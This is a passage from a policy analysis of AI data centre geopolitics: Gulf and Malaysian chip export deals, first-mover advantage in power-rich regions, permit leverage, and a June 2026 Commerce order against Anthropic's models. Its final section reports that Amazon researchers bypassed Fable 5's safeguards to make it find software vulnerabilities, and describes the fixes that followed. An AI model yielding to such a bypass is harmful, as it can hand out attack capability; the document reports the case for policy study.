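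American cloud companies are the obvious replacements for Chinese customers because they are exempt from the new country licence. A Malaysian data centre owner that has lost its Chinese customers will be in a poor position to negotiate rent with these companies.

Malaysia's government has chosen to cooperate. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centre operators to comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The ministry will notify 117 approved projects once Washington formally explains the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government has asked Washington in particular about services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). It is also considering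 a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips (Park, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 2026).

Malaysia had little influence over the rule's timing. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), another Reuters report, links the rule to Trump's trip to meet President Xi and to criticism of the Commerce Department over smuggling.

### What each side obtained

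| Host | What it gave or promised | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States over ten years, reduced AI ties with China, security controls, most of the chips for American companies | A reported 500,000 chips a year, licence-free access for approved recipients, easier access to some military and space goods |
| Saudi Arabia | Large orders from Nvidia and AMD, joint projects with American companies, security and reporting terms | Approval for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s |
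| Malaysia | Its own export permit for American chips, investigations, a promise to comply | Nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, but no allotment, and a licence requirement for companies without American headquarters |

The Emirati pledge is probably worth less than it sounds. It covers many industries besides AI, and $140 billion a year would be about a quarter of the country's GDP. Tom's Hardware reports that the two sides are expected to match each other's contributions dollar for dollar. If Emirati investors had to match Stargate UAE's $30 billion cost with spending in the United States, that money could pay for another gigawatt of capacity there.

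The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that an earlier plan would have approved up to about 100,000 chips a year. Some American officials thought that the United States got too little in return for the increase to 500,000, especially on China, and that the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions. The UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing technology supply chains, in January 2026.

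### Who controls chips abroad

Supporters of the exports believe the United States keeps control because the hosts will always need more chips. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that approving exports with security standards attached encourages other countries to choose American technology over Chinese. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE.

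Opponents answer that once the chips are abroad, another government controls the building, the electricity and the police. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reports concern that China could obtain American hardware. A host government could also seize the chips, or let customers use them that the US would have refused.

Malaysia provides evidence for both views. The mere expectation of a licence requirement apparently stopped many new loans, so Washington strongly influences future construction. But Chinese companies may have used large numbers of advanced chips in the region for months before American officials acted. Much of that use may have been lawful or in a legal grey area, so it reflects badly written American rules as much as weak control by the host country.

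A halt to shipments also reduces the number of working chips only slowly. If the UAE received its full 1.5 million chips by the end of 2027 and the United States then cut it off, about 1.16 million would still be running five years later, assuming 5% of the working chips failed each year and none were replaced. They would fall further behind newer chips every year, which would matter a lot to a company training leading models but much less to a government that wanted compute for surveillance or its armed forces.

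Who operates the chips therefore matters more than the total number. The American government can order Microsoft to stop serving a customer in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft can cut off access remotely. The government has no such direct authority over an Emirati operator such as G42. Under the reported 80/20 split, G42 would hold up to 300,000 chips by the end of 2027, enough for 750 MW of data centre capacity.

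G42 is trying to reassure Washington with a pilot system it calls a common operating picture. The system uses cryptography to show American officials in real time who is using G42's chips, which could reveal misuse much sooner than an inspection. But Jacob Helberg, an American official, has described it as voluntary, and it can only alert the United States to misuse. If the Emirati government had ordered the misuse, Washington would still have to rely on threats to stop it.

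The condition that G42 become an American company or reapply by April 2027 partly addresses this weakness. If it became American, G42 would be directly subject to American orders and penalties. But its data centres would still stand on Emirati land and depend on Emirati power, and its managers there could face conflicting orders from the two governments.

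## Does arriving first in a power-rich region give a lasting advantage?

A head start in a power-rich region can be worth billions of dollars and still disappear once rivals have power too. G42 had a head start in Abu Dhabi because it could start building without waiting years for a grid connection. Other developers and governments want the same advantage, and many expect it to last. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democracies have only "a narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure.

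### What makes a region power-rich

A region is power-rich, for a project of a given size, if its grid can deliver that much extra power to a suitable site by the date the project needs it. It has to do so in the hours when supply is tightest, without cutting off existing customers:

deliverable power by a given date = the smaller of (spare generation in the tightest hours, spare network capacity to the site)

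The power a region can offer a new data centre is very different from its total output. Suppose one region has 60 GW of power stations and needs all of them to cover peak demand and its safety reserve. Another has 10 GW, needs 8 GW for the same purposes, and has a line that can carry another 1 GW to an empty site. The first region has six times the generating capacity but no power to spare for a new data centre, while the second can supply 1 GW.

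PJM resembles the larger region. It runs the biggest grid in the United States, but in 2025 it couldn't buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand, according to Works in Progress. A region can also stop being power-rich. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028.

### The argument for a lasting lead

A company has a first-mover advantage if arriving earlier lets it earn more or control more compute than an equally capable rival. A host region has one if data centres keep coming because others are already there, even after its spare power has run out. A region can keep its advantage when one tenant replaces another, and a company can build its next campus elsewhere.

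The argument that early arrival gives a lasting advantage has five steps:

1. Few sites can get a large amount of power quickly.
2. Whoever gets a connection at one of them keeps it, often for decades.
3. Opening a few months sooner is worth more than cheaper electricity.
4. Early sites attract fibre-optic cables, skilled workers and later expansion.
5. Late arrivals therefore pay more, wait longer or build somewhere worse.

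### How scarce quick sites are

RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 22 American sites: 17 Department of Energy sites, two private data centres and three retired power plants. Most had moderate potential. The highest ranked were the Stargate campus and the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, both in Texas, and a federal weapons campus in Kansas City. Most of the sites already had heavy electrical equipment, so an average piece of land would probably do worse. But RAND covered too few private sites to show how many good ones a determined developer could find.

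Latecomers seem to get worse service. Rob Gramlich, head of the consultancy Grid Strategies, told Fortune (2026) that utilities don't generally connect customers they can't serve reliably. New data centres may therefore have to wait years for full service or accept power that the utility can interrupt.

However, the number of sites that can get power quickly isn't fixed. Researchers at Duke University estimate that the American grid has room for 76 GW of interruptible demand, according to Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy. That is more than the 56 GW of data centres that the United States will have at the end of 2026, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). If most AI companies accepted such interruptions, places with firm power would lose much of their scarcity value. But data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, as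 Ostrovsky (2026) points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from Epoch AI.

Developers can also power a site quickly by generating electricity there. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect more than half of the data centre capacity added each year to use on-site power by 2028. If they are right, developers will choose regions less for spare grid capacity and more for gas pipelines and air permits.

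### Does power limit American building?

The value of an early connection depends partly on whether the United States is short of power in general or only in particular places. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on American compute. RAND predicted in a 2025 report that AI data centres would need 68 GW worldwide by 2027 if chip supply kept growing exponentially. It also warned that power shortages and slow permits could push American companies abroad, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

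NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. It attributes this mainly to shortages of electrical equipment. Transformers used to take 24 to 30 months to arrive and now take four or five years.

Ostrovsky thinks American supply will "probably" keep up. Generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, and electricity prices have barely risen since the early 2000s, adjusted for inflation. This suggests the country stopped building power stations because it didn't need more, and could start again. Electricity is also cheap compared with chips, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

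Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts generation at about 7% of a data centre's cost. By its figures, if the largest technology companies paid $200 billion for 100 GW of generation that would normally cost $100 billion, the extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of turbine manufacturers' investment at the current rate. A premium of that size should persuade the manufacturers to expand.

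The disagreement is mostly about whether developers can get power sooner by spending more. A turbine company that receives a huge order today still needs time to build a factory and train workers, and a developer whose transformer arrives in 2030 can't use it before then, however much it pays. But wealthy buyers can use smaller turbines, outbid other industries for equipment, or build where a grid connection already exists.

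So far, American companies have mostly worked around the power shortage. Everlyn and colleagues count more than twice as much data centre capacity in the United States as in China, although an American analyst told Fortune (2025) that people in China regard power for data centres as a "solved problem". Epoch AI's *AI energy use* shows that the power capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano, an economist at University College Dublin, says in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* that the shortage is less about total electricity than about local bottlenecks, because data centres grow faster than the grid around them. His view fits the evidence best. The shortage seems to have changed where American companies build and delayed many projects, but it hasn't yet stopped total capacity from growing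 very quickly.

### What a month's delay costs

One rental contract gives a rough idea of how much revenue a gigawatt brings in. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, using 4.5 GW. That is about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year.

The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $30 billion to build and equip, of which $20 billion is computing hardware. It assumes that the hardware lasts five years and everything else lasts 20. The electricity price is 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bottom of Ostrovsky's range for the inflation-adjusted average American price since 2000. Large data centres usually pay less than the average customer, so this price probably overstates the importance of electricity.

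| One gigawatt for one year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.3 |
| Computing hardware | −4.0 |
| Buildings and other equipment | −0.5 |
| Return to lenders and investors, at 10% of $30 billion | −3.0 |
| Electricity | −1.3 |
| Left over, before staff and maintenance | 4.5 |

If the developer hasn't bought its chips yet, each month of delay costs it about $375 million in lost profit, the same as paying an extra 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for a year. If the chips are already in the building, each month of delay costs about $1 billion, because electricity is the only large expense the developer avoids.

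Paying twice as much for electricity would cost an extra $6.6 billion over the five-year life of the chips, as much as a delay of 17 or 18 months would cost. So the developer does better to choose the expensive site unless the cheaper one can open within about a year and a half of it. The average wait for a grid connection in the United States is four years, so the claim that speed matters more than price is well supported for now.

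The cost of waiting depends heavily on the rent for compute, though. If rents fell by a third, the developer would barely break even, and waiting would cost it almost nothing as long as it hadn't bought the chips. Such a fall is quite possible, because AI companies are trying to open many gigawatts at once. A developer that arrived early would then have had a few years of good profits that a later rival would never get.

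### Old chips and long-lived connections

A common objection is that AI chips become outdated in a few years, so a company that filled its building with them in 2024 has no lasting lead. Nvidia and AMD now release a new generation of data centre chips about once a year, according to S&P Global.

A grid connection stays valuable after the chips it powers become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware gets about 40% more efficient each year. At that rate, a company that replaces all its chips after five years gets 5.4 times as much compute from the same connection. It may need new cooling and wiring, since a Rubin GPU can draw 2.3 kW, roughly twice as much as a Blackwell GPU, but these are much easier to replace than a high-voltage line.

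A rival that connects to the grid five years later can install the same new chips, so the early company loses its lead in technology. But it keeps its grid connection, and if the region has no spare capacity left, other companies may be unable to connect. Frequent chip upgrades therefore shift the value of arriving early from computing hardware to grid capacity.

Another objection is that governments can take back unused capacity. Ofgem's proposed milestones in Britain would apply to projects already in the queue, and AEP Ohio charges for capacity whether or not the customer uses it. These rules threaten a company that has reserved power without building anything. They affect a company with a running data centre much less, and most authorities have been reluctant to change the terms of connections already in use. A company that arrives early will probably keep the capacity it uses, but it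 may lose what it holds for later expansion.

### Northern Virginia

Northern Virginia has had the longest time to develop a regional advantage. Its cluster began with fibre rather than unusually plentiful electricity. Internet companies set up a major exchange for network traffic in the Washington suburbs in the early 1990s, and Amazon opened its first cloud region there in 2006. Each new data centre made it more useful to build the next one nearby. Virginia's legislative audit agency estimated in 2024 that the area held 13% of the world's data centre capacity.

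Developers kept applying to build in the cluster after its spare power ran out. In 2022 the local utility, Dominion, temporarily stopped making new connections in part of Loudoun County because its transmission lines were full. By 2024 it was warning that the largest projects could wait up to seven years. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) cites modelling by the Electric Power Research Institute which suggests that data centres could use nearly 60% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, but it stresses how uncertain such forecasts are.

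This supports the idea that early sites attract later ones, but mainly for cloud services, whose customers want fast responses and connections to many other networks. Training an AI model requires neither. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. None of the three is in Virginia. The region kept its existing business, but developers built the largest new AI campuses where they could get power sooner.

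New projects seem to be spreading out worldwide, too. The ten largest markets are still attractive, but Kim, Prasad and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Powering Data* that these markets have just over 15% of the capacity under development.

Success has also made Northern Virginia less welcoming. Loudoun County ended by-right approval in 2025, and from January 2027 Virginia's utility regulator requires new Dominion customers of 25 MW or more to sign 14-year contracts with minimum payments. Ostrovsky notes that electricity prices in Virginia rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025, perhaps because data centres helped pay for the existing grid. That may be changing. An independent market monitor attributes up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices across PJM's region to data centres. (The rise compares the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier.)

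Companies that built in Loudoun before 2022 have power, nearby customers and zoning approval that a newcomer would struggle to get. A company that wants to build there today faces a long wait, and an elected board has to vote on its project.

### Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, opened Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024. xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it finished the site in 122 days after others told it to expect 24 months, then doubled it to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days. Ostrovsky puts the first phase at 140 MW. At $375 million per gigawatt per month, opening a 140 MW site 20 months early would be worth about $1 billion. The 24-month estimate comes from xAI, so the true gain may have been smaller.

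Memphis was not power-rich by the definition above, at least for a project of that size and timetable. The company generated its own electricity with gas turbines, which it at first ran without a permit. Nitrogen dioxide pollution rose sharply in the surrounding area, according to an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that Ostrovsky cites. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* says was "possibly to secure faster approval".

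Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had the most compute of any AI data centre for only about nine months, from September 2024 until New Carlisle overtook it in June 2025. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft and Meta have also held it. SpaceXAI has regained the lead, but it had to build a second, much larger data centre, Colossus 2, to do so.

SpaceXAI's position in Memphis has lasted better. Epoch projects that Colossus 2 will grow from 946 MW of computing equipment to 1,531 MW in early 2027. SpaceXAI has leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which also uses part of Colossus 2. The early start left SpaceXAI with sites that competitors will pay for, but it didn't stop those competitors from training leading models. The city's advantage depends on residents continuing to tolerate the expansion, and the pollution has already angered many of them.

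### Horinger

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the regions that Beijing chose for its western computing hubs. Horinger has abundant energy and official support, and local authorities demolished villages there to make room for data centres.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that the site has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings can use, then estimated which Huawei chips were available to fill them. They estimate that the site has as much compute as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000, the top of which is 13% of Colossus 2.

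Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the power in use, which makes it possible to split the gap in two:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in use | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 480 | 1,180 | 2.5 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 |

Huawei's chips do about 40% as much work per megawatt as those at Colossus 2. If Horinger used 946 MW with its present mix of chips, it would have about 450,000 H100-equivalents, still less than half as many as Colossus 2.

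The rest of the gap exists because Horinger runs far fewer chips, and a lack of electricity doesn't seem to be the reason. The four buildings designed for AI have enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment. Epoch expects them to use 216 MW once they are all running, because only about 76% of racks in the area are occupied. Huawei's limited production is a more likely explanation for the empty racks than weak demand. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, and say export controls block its best ways to catch up.

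Other sites in Inner Mongolia face the same shortage. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre there, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production. Outlook Business reports that scarce memory could limit Huawei's output of the chip to the low hundreds of thousands this year, and that DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill. Trivium China (2026) found that in May 2026 the whole region had about as much AI compute as Colossus 1. Projects already operating accounted for only 7.5% of the region's planned 731 billion yuan investment in computing.

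Yew and Wen (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026) suggest that China's huge expansion of power supply could still help it narrow the gap. This would become much more plausible if Huawei produced more chips or Washington and Beijing let more Nvidia chips into China. A region with spare power could then fill new data centres without the wait American developers face. But construction would still take time. At Horinger, the first working building took 20 months from land clearing, slightly longer than at Abilene, and Epoch expects the next new building in early 2028. Inner Mongolia's power supply puts it in a good position if the chips arrive, but so far it hasn't given the region a lead.

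### Power or early permission

Comparing early and late applicants on the same grid is the easiest way to separate the value of permission to connect from the value of the region's power. In central Ohio, customers with 12.2 GW of older contracts have a place on the network, while those who applied later must wait until at least 2031 for a new line. Both groups want power from the same region, so the difference between them comes from when they signed. The older customers are also exempt from the new tariff, which saves a 100 MW data centre nearly $10 million in the first year. Getting service two years earlier would be worth far more, about $900 million for an AI data centre of that size at the profit estimated above.

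Permits also determine whether latecomers can get round a shortage. Suppose one company opens a 1 GW data centre today with a grid connection, while an equally good rival nearby faces a four-year wait. Waiting would cost the rival $18 billion in lost profit. If the authorities let it build a gas plant in 15 months, roughly the time Crusoe needed for a smaller one, it would lose $5.6 billion before opening. If its electricity then cost twice as much for the remaining 33 months, it would lose another $3.6 billion. The total is about $9 billion, half the cost of waiting, so a government that refused the gas plant would roughly double the early company's advantage.

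Spare power largely explains which region developers choose for their first large campus. It explains less of any lasting advantage they gain there, because money can largely replace it. Generation is a small share of the total cost, and customers can be flexible or build elsewhere. It is harder to buy local approval or a place in a closed queue. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, predicts that the November elections will push developers to less advantageous places and make them wait longer for electricity. If so, the approvals that companies already hold in the best places will become more valuable, even if those places have no spare power left.

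Probably more than half of a company's lasting advantage from arriving first comes from permission granted before the rules tightened, though no one has measured the split directly. A host region's advantage depends more on power lines, fibre and a trained workforce, which stay when a tenant leaves. But the region can't turn these assets into compute without chips, and it gains nothing further from these assets if its voters refuse the next data centre.

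## How control of permits becomes leverage over AI computing

If early permission to build is worth billions of dollars to a company, the government that grants it can ask for something in return. Governments have so far asked mostly for money, investment and a more reliable grid. They have seldom used a permit to influence how a company secures or tests its AI models, though the United States has tried at least three times since January 2025.

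### How much a government can ask for

Leverage is the ability to obtain conditions from a developer because refusing them would cost it more than accepting them. It has an upper limit:

largest cost the developer will accept = value of this site − value of its next best option

Suppose a developer could open a 1 GW campus in one region next year, and its best alternative is an identical campus elsewhere that would open 18 months later. At the earlier estimate of $375 million in lost profit for each month of delay, the first site is worth $6.75 billion more. The first region's government can ask for conditions that cost the developer up to that amount, but if they cost more, the developer will go elsewhere.

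A rival with a quicker site reduces the figure:

| The developer's next best option | Most the first government can ask |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months later | $6.75 billion |
| Opens 4 months later | $1.5 billion |
| Opens 4 months later, with conditions costing $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Opens at the same time, with no conditions | Nothing |

If the two governments agreed on common terms, the developer could avoid them only by choosing the site that opens 18 months later, and the limit would return to $6.75 billion. A national law can likewise set common terms for states or counties that would otherwise undercut each other.

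A government will usually get less than the most a developer would concede, because the government also loses something if the developer leaves. Pike County in Ohio, for example, would lose up to $1.5 billion in payments. Officials also rarely know how good the developer's alternatives are, and the developer has reason to exaggerate them. Texas requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere, which should help officials judge those alternatives.

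The limit also falls when the rent for compute falls, because a delay then costs the developer less. Governments that want something from AI companies therefore have more leverage during a boom.

A permit condition can cost the developer little and matter a great deal to the public. Letting government researchers test a model before release might cost a company a few million dollars in staff time, so a government could obtain this access even from a weak bargaining position. Companies may resist for other reasons, such as fear of leaks or a delayed release.

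The United States has much more leverage over foreign campuses that depend on its chips. If a 1 GW campus abroad had to use Huawei's less efficient chips, and earned 40% of the usual revenue at the same cost, it would take in $5.3 billion a year and spend $8.8 billion. Without American chips, the developer's best option would be not to build, which earns nothing. Washington could therefore in theory ask for the whole profit from a campus with American chips, about $22 billion over five years. That helps explain why the Gulf states offered so much.

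### After the money is spent

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about American multinational companies, the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how such bargains change. A government that wants a copper mine offers low taxes, because the mining company could invest elsewhere. Once the mine is open, the company can't move it, so the government raises the taxes or demands a share of the business. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

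A data centre is easier to move than a mine. About $20 billion of the $30 billion cost of a 1 GW campus is for computing hardware, which the owner can truck elsewhere, leaving the other $10 billion behind. If the owner had to pay for a second building and lost six months of revenue during the move, leaving would cost about $16 billion. In the example above, the developer would have abandoned the project before construction if the conditions cost more than $6.75 billion. Once the campus is built, it would accept conditions costing more than twice as much. The $16 billion is a low estimate, since few empty buildings with a gigawatt of power are available.

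The government can use this stronger position only if the law lets it reopen the terms. It usually cannot reopen the terms of planning consent, because a council decides once and vested rights then protect the developer. The council keeps some leverage if the developer wants to expand.

Electricity is different because a data centre needs it every hour, so a regulator can change rates or require the customer to accept curtailment long after the building opens. Quebec's proposed rate would apply to existing data centres after a five-year adjustment. Third Way, a Washington think tank, reports that Virginia should raise $600 million a year from taxes on data centres' electricity use. That statewide total is less than the cost of a two-month delay to a single 1 GW campus, so few owners would leave because of it. However, a utility that can physically cut the power may have no legal right to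 do so except in an emergency or when the customer doesn't pay.

Export licensing also gives a state leverage after the first chips are delivered, because chips wear out and become outdated. A campus with 400,000 Blackwell GPUs that replaces its hardware every five years needs 80,000 new GPUs a year on average, and each order shipped abroad may need permission. G42's approval in the UAE expires in April 2027 regardless of how many chips it has installed. This pressure works slowly, because installed chips keep running when new licences are refused.

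Developers protect themselves with long leases, fixed payments and contracts that limit later changes. A government that wants a second campus has reason to treat the owner of the first fairly. It may also have come to depend on the first data centre, especially if a public utility has built expensive power lines to serve it.

### The four permits compared

| Permit | Who grants it | Can it be revoked? | How easily can developers avoid it? | Can it single out AI? | What governments have obtained |
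|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land consent | Local government, or the state as landlord | Rarely, once construction is under way | Easily, by building in another county | Zoning can single out data centres; a landlord can also choose by tenant and use | Payments to local authorities, cleanup of a federal site |
| Grid connection | A network company under a regulator | Mostly only unused capacity | With on-site generation, at a cost | Hardly in the United States; British ministers can favour AI sites | Minimum payments in Ohio, emergency cut-offs in Texas |
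| Electricity supply | A utility, its regulator or a minister | Rates and terms can change | With on-site generation, if the government allows it | Yes, where the supplier is public | Extra payments and power cuts offered in British Columbia, support for domestic chips in China |
| Chip export licence | BIS | Yes for future shipments, but installed chips keep working | With difficulty | Yes, by chip, user and use | Investment and security promises from the Gulf |

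The export licence is the strongest of the four permits, but it doesn't apply to chips that American companies use in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies do much of their computing. There, the federal government has to rely on its own land, faster permits or new laws.

### Security and testing terms on federal land

President Biden's January 2025 order on federal sites went furthest in attaching conditions about AI to land. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to ask applicants what AI training they planned and how they would secure it. As far as the law allowed, the leases would then have required tenants to:

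- follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which also covered model weights
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on evaluating models for national security and other serious risks
- report their investors, and limit the role of any that the departments considered a security risk
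- give the government access to models for national security work, on terms at least as good as market rates
- plan to offer spare compute to start-ups and small firms.

The evaluations would have covered any model that a tenant developed, ran or stored at the site, so a tenant couldn't have avoided them just by training a model elsewhere. But the order set no standard for models to meet and gave evaluators no power to stop a release. The government would have received information about dangerous models and decided later what to do with it.

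President Trump had already revoked the order, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, so the Energy Department's later lease at Portsmouth wasn't subject to these terms.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which the Biden administration issued the day before its order on federal sites, put similar conditions on exported chips. Buyers using the exception for allied countries had to certify that, unless BIS agreed, they wouldn't rent out the chips to train the most advanced closed models for companies from outside the allied group. For buyers with at least 253 million TPP, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to send BIS the certificate. Allied companies could keep such models' weights in many other countries, but only in facilities that met specified security guidelines. The Trump administration also dropped this rule before companies had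 to comply, so there is no evidence from either policy on whether such conditions work.

### Faster permits in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress wants the federal government to offer developers faster construction in return for better security. It proposes "special compute zones" where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW. The institute sees weak security as a market failure. An AI company pays the full cost of defending its models against the best Chinese state-backed hackers, and may fall behind competitors that spend less. But if someone steals a powerful model, much of the harm falls on the public. Making help with energy and permits conditional on security would make the spending worthwhile for the company.

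In *Compute in America*, the institute's Arnab Datta suggests faster federal loans, simpler environmental reviews and the use of retiring coal plants that already have grid connections. He would also use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put some orders ahead of others, to get turbines to data centres sooner. In his view, permitting delays caused by the risk of lawsuits are a bigger barrier than a lack of energy.

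Opening a 5 GW campus a year early would be worth $22.5 billion at the earlier profit estimate. If very strong security added 5% to its $150 billion cost, or $7.5 billion, the developer would still be $15 billion better off. (The 5% is invented, and the profit per gigawatt could fall if many such campuses opened together.)

The offer loses value when developers can get the same help without conditions. Portsmouth already has a managed federal permitting timetable, and the permitting Act that Trump signed on 3 December should make many approvals easier. An administration that wanted to trade permits for security would have had a stronger offer before that law passed.

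The idea has also reached Europe, where the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has proposed an EU regulation that would require member states to create special compute zones with fast-track rules. AI Now Institute's *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* argues that special zones lack accountability to local people and that the benefits rarely reach residents. It mainly criticises tax breaks, which aren't central to the security proposal, but faster permits can also leave residents less time to object.

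### Compute as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through hardware. Regulators can detect and count large numbers of chips and keep them from particular users, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them almost for free. Sastry and colleagues think governments could use computing power to see who is developing powerful AI, direct resources towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. They also warn that this could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they advise against regulating small-scale computing.

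The argument that control of permits gives leverage over AI computing fits chip licences better than the other permits. A 1 GW campus is easy to detect and its power use is easy to measure, but land and grid connections don't come from a handful of suppliers, as advanced chips do. In the United States, a developer can approach thousands of counties and many utilities, so no single county or utility controls much of the country's compute.

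Some critics doubt that the amount of compute is an adequate measure of risk. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because better data and training methods let smaller models match older, larger ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 1 GW today would need 125 MW in two years.

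*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) raises another problem, which is that a limit on training compute doesn't capture the capability models can gain by using more compute when they answer questions. This is less of a problem for data centre permits, since they cover the building's power or chips however the owner uses them.

The more serious objection is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls over time. A government that controls the largest sites can influence which companies reach a new level first, but it can't expect to keep the same capability out of smaller data centres for many years.

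### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department tested the limits of its export powers by applying them to AI models instead of chips. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was for selected partners working on cyber defence.

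Three days later the department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

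The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to find software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports conflicting accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too.

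Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's method had produced one working demonstration of an attack, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could reproduce it. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the eight included other companies' models, and the government could run the same test.

On 26 June the department allowed some organisations to use Mythos again. In the letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

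By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, and compute for testing. Here & Now's *Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are back on the market* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks".

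These promises resemble the evaluation terms in Biden's order, though Anthropic needed no federal land. Some only extended work the company had done with the government for nearly two years. The government still had very strong leverage, because each day it refused an export licence kept Anthropic's two best models off the market, and no other country could grant that licence.

The legal basis was much weaker. The department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department uses such letters fairly regularly for chip technology going to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence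 users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals from every country.

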